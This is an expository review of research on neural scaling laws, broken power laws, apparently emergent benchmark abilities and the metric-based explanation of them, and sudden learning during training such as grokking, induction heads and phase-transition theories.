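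But the advice may depend on the training method. In preliminary tests where Barkeshli and colleagues used a different method to set the starting parameters and learning rates as models grow, the best model size grew only as C^0.42. Hoffmann's formula also assumes that a model is trained on each piece of text only once, so it doesn't apply directly when a developer runs out of new text.

### Broken power laws

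Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a rival formula that allows the slope to change. With a single break, it can be written as

y = E + k × x^(−p) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−qf)

Here x is the input, such as data or compute, and d is the value of x around which the slope changes. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent −p. When x is far above d, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−q), so the exponent becomes −(p + q). The smaller f is, the sharper the break. The general version has one such factor for each break.

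The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to smaller training runs and tested its forecasts on larger ones. It gave the best forecasts for 69 percent of image-recognition tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, a larger share than any of four simpler formulas.

For language-model loss, though, adding breaks to the power law improved forecasts far less than adding a floor did, at least over the range tested. In tests on models of five sizes, forecasts from a plain power law without a floor were off by 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a floor reduced the error to between 0.03 and 0.17 percent, and the broken law's error was similar, at 0.04 to 0.10 percent.

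A sharp break is also very hard to predict. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found a break at about 415 training examples, after which performance improved much faster. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from at least 415 examples. They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

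Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more general formula that allows several inputs, such as model size and training steps, to vary at once. On Hoffmann's data, its forecasts for runs left out of the fit had a typical error of 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for Hoffmann's formula. But the general formula also needed data from close to each break to predict what came after it. The long record of smoothly falling loss is a good reason to expect the trend to continue for a while, but it can't rule out a later break.

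### Why the loss might follow a power law

A good theory might predict where a break is likely, but researchers have not agreed on a theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the cause of the power law as unclear. One popular idea is that the law reflects power laws in language itself, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. Some versions derive the curve from many separate skills, a few common and most rare.

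Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data are necessary for scaling laws. They made an Erdős–Rényi random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point. Most points had a similar number of links, so the sequences contained no equivalent of Zipf's law. They then trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point.

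The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of about −1.03 for parameters and −0.75 for data. Power laws fitted much better than exponential curves, with about a seventh of the squared error for parameters and a twenty-fourth for data. This is good evidence that a smooth power law in the loss does not require power laws in the data. Ordinary statistics may be part of the reason, since even estimating the probabilities by counting how often each move occurred would give an excess loss that shrank in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

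The data still affect how fast the loss falls. When the researchers replaced the random network with simple statistics about which token follows which in real text, the parameter exponent was about −0.98, compared with about −0.5 for real text under a similar training method. More complex text gave smaller returns to model size, at least in these small models.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, asked what a larger model learns that a smaller one does not. They started from the scaling law. If D is unlimited, the data term in Hoffmann's formula disappears but the size term remains. So with Besiroglu's constants, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it saw. This calculation assumes that the formula holds for unlimited data, which nobody can check, and that the small model gets no better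 data or training method.

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. Each network had room for a limited number of features and kept those that reduced the total error most. Small networks therefore failed to learn rare and complex tasks, even though they could have learned them if trained on those tasks alone. In another experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little whenever the task returned, then forgot it as training on the common tasks resumed. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed the networks less, and they kept what they had learned about the rare one.

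The researchers then added new tasks to the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Again, only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In their mathematical model, each rare feature has a critical network size, below which training on common tasks keeps erasing it. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly with model size even if models can't learn some tasks until they reach a certain size.

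## Abilities that appear suddenly on benchmarks

If small models can't learn some tasks, their scores on benchmarks that test those tasks should stay near the level of random guessing, even as their loss falls. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They also describe the change as a phase transition, though a single curve per model family isn't enough to show a phase transition in the strict sense.

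| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
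| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Each row gives the smallest model that did better than chance or, for the two tasks where models wrote out their steps, the smallest that benefited from doing so. The ability could first appear anywhere between that model and the next smaller one. For GPT-3 on MMLU, those two models differ by a factor of 13 in compute.

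Benchmark scores that stay flat as compute grows can still rise with more compute, as they did on Word in Context. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame, and they proposed a different kind of network. The largest version of PaLM kept the same basic design and beat chance with roughly ten times the compute.

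The amount of compute needed also depends on the model. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They present their figures as examples and don't claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

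### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Under a rule called exact match, a model earns a point for a ten-token answer only if it gets all ten tokens right. If the model gets each token right with probability p and the tokens are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p^10.

| Probability per token | Average loss per token | Tokens right out of ten | Whole answer right |
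|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 34.9% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the exact-match score from 0.1 percent to 35 percent. Each step in the table adds one correct token, but the first step increases the score by half a percentage point and the last by 24 points.

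The calculation doesn't explain why accuracy per token improves so quickly. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 means cutting the loss on these tokens by a factor of 6.6. If that loss fell only as compute to the power −0.05, as the loss on ordinary text did in Kaplan's experiments, the improvement would take more than 10^16 times the compute. Models must therefore improve at arithmetic much faster than at predicting text in general, and exact-match scoring can't cause that difference. Schaeffer and colleagues assume a power law in their example, but only as an illustration, and they don't specify the exponent.

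Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

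### Testing the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3 by having it multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped between model sizes. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size.

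With enough test questions, every model did better than chance, even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts for an answer of L tokens. This is strong evidence that the scoring created the apparent jump in these two tasks. Edit distance has a weakness too, because it ignores place value. If the right answer is 8,431 and each digit is a token, 8,430 and 1,431 get the same score, although the second is off by 7,000.

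Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results for those. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how BIG-Bench's creators had proposed measures of how steadily or abruptly scores improve. Schaeffer and colleagues used one that divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change from one size to the next. For example, scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a value of 4, while scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40 give 39.

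By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Exact match and multiple choice accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on a list that Wei had compiled by hand. The strength of this evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. Chance may also have produced some of the jumps. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families allow up to 88,000 combinations, and some will look abrupt from noise alone.

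Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model earns the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. But the score on a whole test jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size. If this happens at different sizes for different questions, the average score rises gradually, so all-or-nothing scoring seems a weaker explanation for sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests than on tests that require long exact answers.

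To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers.

They also created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One set of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

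These experiments show that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. They can't show that it did so in every published case, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models have real emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Jumps that remain

As with finished chips, a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can still matter. Snell, Wallace and colleagues note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome people care about is all-or-nothing. For example, a program to break into a computer is harmless if one essential line is wrong.

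Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Snell and colleagues still found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured the probability of the right answer. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam.

Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss scored almost the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were two exams and a set of maths word problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

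After that point, the scores climbed gradually, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a leap to high performance. A forecaster with only the earlier scores could not have located the bend, but could have followed the curve once it began to rise. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tasks are harder than the others, and compare the pattern to grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. The value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text and tokens as theirs.

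Their results also reveal a problem with the Brier score, where lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, while one that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. In Du's experiments, the Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve is weak evidence of smooth learning unless someone compares it with the score for giving every option the same probability. This also applies to the LaMDA test.

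### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted them into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, when the average started to climb steeply.

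One of Wu and Lo's hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct choice is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave this choice an average probability of 18 percent. They gave 29 percent to flow from hot to cold without external energy, which would be correct if the question did not contain "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models may first learn to answer the question as if the negation were absent, which makes them worse, and only later learn to account for it.

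Wu and Lo judged a question's difficulty by how badly the models below the jump did on it. Questions chosen for bad results tend to look more average on new models, which could explain part of the later recovery on hard questions. But the same effect should have lowered the scores on easy questions, and they rose. The opposing trends don't replace the metric explanation in every case. With a continuous score, improvement on a set of Persian questions became smooth, while MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems still showed a sharp rise.

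They used the two trends to forecast the jump using only smaller models. Their method fits one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extends both, averages them and converts the result to accuracy. On three benchmarks it predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve did. However, they located each jump by eye in the full data before deciding which models to leave out, and they chose the type of curve for each group after seeing the pattern. A forecaster who has seen only a flat line and doesn't know whether it will ever rise couldn't do either.

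### Repeated runs at the same size

Chance affects where a jump appears, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition task. They also compared how accuracy on a counting task changed with model size for different random seeds. Accuracy jumped between two neighbouring sizes with one seed but rose almost in a straight line with another, although the data and training settings were identical.

A single series of runs can easily mislead. Suppose a model either learns a skill or fails completely, and the probability of learning it rises gradually over four increasing sizes, from 10 percent to 40, 70 and 95 percent. If many researchers each train one model per size, 75 percent of them will see a single clean jump from failure to success, but not all at the same size. Of all the researchers, 24 percent will see the jump at the second size, 36 percent at the third and 15 percent at the fourth.

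Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated runs of a language model using two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of each model's top layers with random values, then trained the model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When 5 percent of the text consisted of MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The larger model did so consistently at only 10 percent.

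The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The copies differed sharply on this skill even though they had learned to predict text about equally well, since their losses on the training text formed a single group. The skill was mostly answering multiple-choice questions in the right format, so a jump in an MMLU score does not necessarily mean that a model has suddenly gained knowledge.

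Another experiment showed that a larger network can fail more completely. Networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Networks with three layers scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because the network had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

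Replacing a few layers is an imperfect substitute for training from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using Pythia language models, which have ten complete training runs at each of five sizes. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the small models never succeeded, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a similar study of leading models.

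Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs both the probability that a training run learns the skill and the score of a run that learns it.

### Predicting scores from the loss

Researchers usually forecast benchmark scores by first predicting the loss from compute, then predicting the score from the loss. The second step is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores rose suddenly, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

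The result also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues used a test of answering questions in conversation to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code.

Trends also depend on other details of the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 percent therefore depends partly on the set-up, and a wider range of models might reveal more trends. It still shows that a forecaster can't assume a smooth relationship without checking.

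These findings conflict with Du's less than they seem to. All of Du's models learned from the same text, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability when the training text stays the same, even if the network's design or the tokens change. Comparing the losses of models from different companies is much less reliable because their training data differ.

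Predicting the start of a rise is harder still, because every available score is at chance. Snell and colleagues found an early signal in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They described a benchmark score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Above E the score is flat. They fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that the rise began in weaker models, at a higher loss. More examples moved the starting point further. They described this shift with

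E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. Extrapolating D down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true starting loss, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked with models trained on only a quarter of the compute needed for the rise. But near a loss of 2.2, Hoffmann's formula implies that lowering the loss by 0.1 takes roughly four to six times the compute, so an error of 0.1 would cancel that lead. The method also requires people to know which ability to look for and to have training examples of it, and they would have neither for an unexpected dangerous ability.

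Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores instead of fitting a formula. They trained it on 144 training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20 percent and the probabilities the language model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of test text.

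Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the advantage of knowing the true future loss. The network also picked the better of two training runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the curves. About 90 percent of the reduction in error came from using the earlier scores and a flexible model. The other 10 percent came from the individual token probabilities, while adding the average loss to the earlier scores brought no improvement.

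This is useful for deciding which training run to continue, but it doesn't test whether a sudden ability in a much larger model can be predicted. The forecasts extend a run whose first fifth is already known, and all the tasks have a fixed set of answers. Many of the scores also changed little. On MMLU, always guessing the average from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, and the network reduced this to 2.0. On BoolQ, it only reduced the error from 7.0 to 5.3 points.

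### A steep rise over eight months

AI models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from almost zero to high levels in less than a year. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, in March 2026. Humans could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The testing conditions alone therefore made a difference of about 30 points.

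The rise was very fast, but two scores eight months apart don't establish a jump. An S-shaped curve from 1 percent to 70.3 percent in that time would take about six and a half months to climb from 10 to 90 percent, slowly enough for monthly tests to track. The scores are also plotted against time, and developers can change a model's size, its training and the compute it spends on each puzzle together over that time. Testing for a threshold in compute would require models of several sizes with the same design and training method, all tested with the same setup and budget per puzzle.

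## Sudden learning of a single skill during training

Benchmark charts usually compare finished models, so they don't show how a skill formed. Researchers can examine a jump more closely by training a small network on a single task and testing it repeatedly during training. They then plot the results against training time, measured in steps (adjustments of the parameters), tokens, or epochs (passes through the training data).

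### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 = 3. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, which gave the network no indication that 4 comes after 3. The network was trained on a random part of the table and had to fill in the rest.

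In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division on the 97-hour dial. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but made very little progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy there only after nearly a million. They named this late generalisation grokking. The rise looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis the flat stretch fills only the first tenth of the run and the rise may fill much of the rest, so the long delay is more remarkable than the speed of the rise.

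The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, each one-point reduction in that percentage raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, a network trained on 25 percent of the table would take between five and eight times as long to generalise as one trained on 30 percent. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test questions rose at almost the same time.

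### The circuit behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network of this kind calculates its answers. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add on a dial with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. They also used weight decay, a rule that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The network memorised the training sums early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. Its final method, or circuit, adds a and b by rotating around a circle:

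1. It represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and does the same for b.
2. It combines them with school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

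With only one value of k, the right answer could score barely higher than a wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the angle is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values of k counted equally, that answer would total 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent. They then applied the same deletions to copies of the network saved earlier in training, measuring the loss with only the five frequencies left in ("restricted loss") and the loss on the training sums with those frequencies taken out ("excluded loss").

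| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | clean-up | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The rise in excluded loss means that the network depended more and more on the circuit, even for sums it had already memorised. The test loss dropped suddenly, and only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, so the smooth progress is visible only inside the network. Because loss is a continuous score, this sudden drop is not a metric threshold of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

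That progress would have been hard to use as a warning. Nanda and colleagues could identify the five frequencies to track only by studying the finished network, and another run may have different ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, such measures typically come from analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to copies of the network from earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the drop would come.

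### Hidden progress on parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task with an even less informative score. The network receives a string of random bits, for example 50, and must determine whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd or even. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, and a guess with two of them right does no better than a coin toss. In the main experiments, the network saw new examples at every step, so it could not succeed by memorising. For most network designs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell rapidly.

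The network seems to have made gradual progress during the plateau rather than searching blindly until it got lucky. The largest change in any parameter kept growing throughout the plateau. A blind search is most likely to succeed on its first try, yet none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. Runs with the same starting parameters also took similar times, even when they were trained on different examples.

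A simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed shows how steady growth can produce such a curve. It splits the bits into three groups, each containing one relevant bit, and multiplies three weighted sums. All weights start at 1. When the network trains on the average of all possible examples, the irrelevant weights stay there, while each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two. Since the three remain equal, each follows

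dw/dt = w²

which has the solution w = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. With 10,000 bits in each group, the irrelevant bits add up to random noise of about 100, so the relevant bit is hard to detect until roughly 99 percent of the time has passed.

Barak and colleagues proved that, as the groups grow, the share of training time spent at 49 percent error or worse approaches 100 percent. The break therefore becomes sharper in larger systems, as the definition of a phase transition requires. Growth in each weight also speeds up growth in the others, but this happens from the start of training, so there is no feedback threshold.

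### A critical amount of data

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network abandons memorised answers because memorising requires larger parameters as the dataset grows, and weight decay penalises large parameters. A circuit that applies the general rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical dataset size, it therefore incurs a smaller penalty than the memorising circuit, so training eventually shifts to it. The shift is delayed because the rule takes longer to learn.

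This explanation led to the new prediction that a network should lose the rule if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues took networks that could add perfectly on the 113-hour dial and trained them further on part of the table. The networks stayed accurate on the other sums when that part was large, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when it was small. The change was sharp and happened at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as predicted. Removing data can therefore reverse the learning, unlike in the protein switch described at the start.

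According to the theory, networks trained on datasets near the critical size could also end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, and at least six finished with intermediate accuracy, such as 83 percent. Others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising.

The theory predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before, and the confirmation of those predictions is good evidence for it. However, Varma and colleagues had to estimate the critical size from experiments because the theory does not provide a way to calculate it. The theory also relies on weight decay, which Power's million-step run did not use. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has some similar effect, which would make the theory incomplete rather than wrong. The critical quantity here is the amount of data rather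 than training time, as in the repeated experiments by Bi and colleagues.

### Induction heads

Language models also learn at least one skill suddenly while training on ordinary text. An attention head is a component of a Transformer that assigns a weight to each token in the text so far and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

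Two attention heads can together predict the next word in the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first adds information about the preceding token to every token, so "sat" carries a record that it came after "cat". At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, puts most of its weight on "sat" because of that record, and raises the probability that "sat" is the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. The two heads must be in different layers because the induction head uses the output of the first, so one-layer models don't form induction heads.

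In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump. This pattern appeared in models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer.

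The timing alone does not prove that the heads caused the improvement, since something else could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the network's design so that the bump came at a different point in training, and the heads formed and in-context learning improved at that new point too. They also switched off individual heads, over 50,000 times across 34 models. They consider the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning to be strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but medium and correlational for large models.

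The timing is unusually regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads appear after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps, where B is the number of text sequences in each step and C is their length in tokens. With 1,024-token sequences, this gives about 2,800 steps at 16 sequences per step and 780 steps at 512. The larger batches need fewer steps but about nine times as many tokens, 407 million instead of 46 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, although the formula was fitted to the same runs. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference, and repeated runs with different random seeds gave similar times.

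Whether induction heads form depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often an earlier token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. When 10 percent of tokens repeated an earlier one, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not if it followed 20 percent of the time or less.

### Theories that predict a phase transition

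Two theories treat such changes as phase transitions in the physicist's sense and derive where they should occur.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed the first of the two heads, which copies information from the preceding token. Their network has a single attention head, and the critical quantity is the number of training sequences. They used Bayesian statistics to calculate which pattern of attention is most probable given the data and starting assumptions about the network. The two candidates are attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and attention placed entirely on the preceding token.

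In the main example, spreading attention evenly is more probable up to about 300 training sequences, and copying is more probable beyond that. The two patterns are like separate valleys, and more data deepens the copying valley until it is the lower of the two. The best pattern then switches without passing through anything in between. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and the usual example is freezing water. For sequences of L tokens, the critical number of training sequences grows roughly as L × (ln L)², so going from 25 to 50 tokens nearly triples it.

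This result depends on softmax, the standard formula that makes attention weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Without softmax, the theory predicts that evenly spread attention develops first, growing continuously from zero, and that copying then strengthens gradually. Networks trained in the ordinary way closely matched the theory in both cases, and the boundary moved as predicted when sequence length and vocabulary changed. For the version without softmax, however, Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that had reached the best solution.

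They conclude that a first-order transition has no measurable warning signs. That is true for someone who watches a single system, but their formula makes it possible to predict the critical number for long sequences by finding it for several shorter lengths and extrapolating, much as Jones did with Hex boards.

The other theory concerns combinations that a network has never seen. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on an artificial language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and ten classes. Things in one class can have the same properties, but the training sentences include only 15 percent of the valid pairs of a thing and a property. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, a network could infer that they share others.

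They treat each pair in the training text as a link between one of E things and one of K properties. If each possible pair has appeared with probability p, a thing links to pK properties on average, and a property links to pE things. A giant component, a connected cluster containing a large share of the things and properties, forms once p²EK passes 1. The critical number of pairs is therefore √(EK), or about 4,000 here. Since training reveals new pairs over time, the number of steps before the transition should be proportional to √K, so it should double when there are four times as many properties.

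The experiments matched this for one skill, choosing a property that suits a thing. When Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by √K, the points at which performance began to climb lined up for different values of K. For another skill, putting scrambled sentences in order, the number of steps before performance began to climb grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties would require eight times as many steps. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things.

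The theory predicts how the threshold moves much better than it predicts where the threshold is. Accuracy began to climb after about 10,000 steps. The network had probably been trained on far more than 4,000 pairs by then, so training on a pair once may not be enough to learn it. Accuracy also rose gradually, from about 15 percent, roughly what memorised pairs could explain, to 30 or 35 percent. The increase was approximately proportional to the logarithm of the amount of data.

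### Whether small tasks exaggerate the sharpness

Power and colleagues say that grokking is much more pronounced on their artificial data than comparable effects are on natural data. The delay before the network generalised was longest when the dataset was close to the smallest that allowed it to generalise. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply. A scarcity of data therefore explains the delay better than it explains the drop.

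Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother curves in practice. Their explanation of the sharp change assumes that the network has only two kinds of solution. A language model probably learns the circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else at many different speeds. It also trains on most of its text only a few times, which makes a long period of memorisation less likely.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression. But Liu and colleagues had to induce it, for example by starting with unusually large parameters, and they could remove it from arithmetic tasks. Their results show that grokking can occur in many settings, but they don't show that it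 is common in ordinary training.

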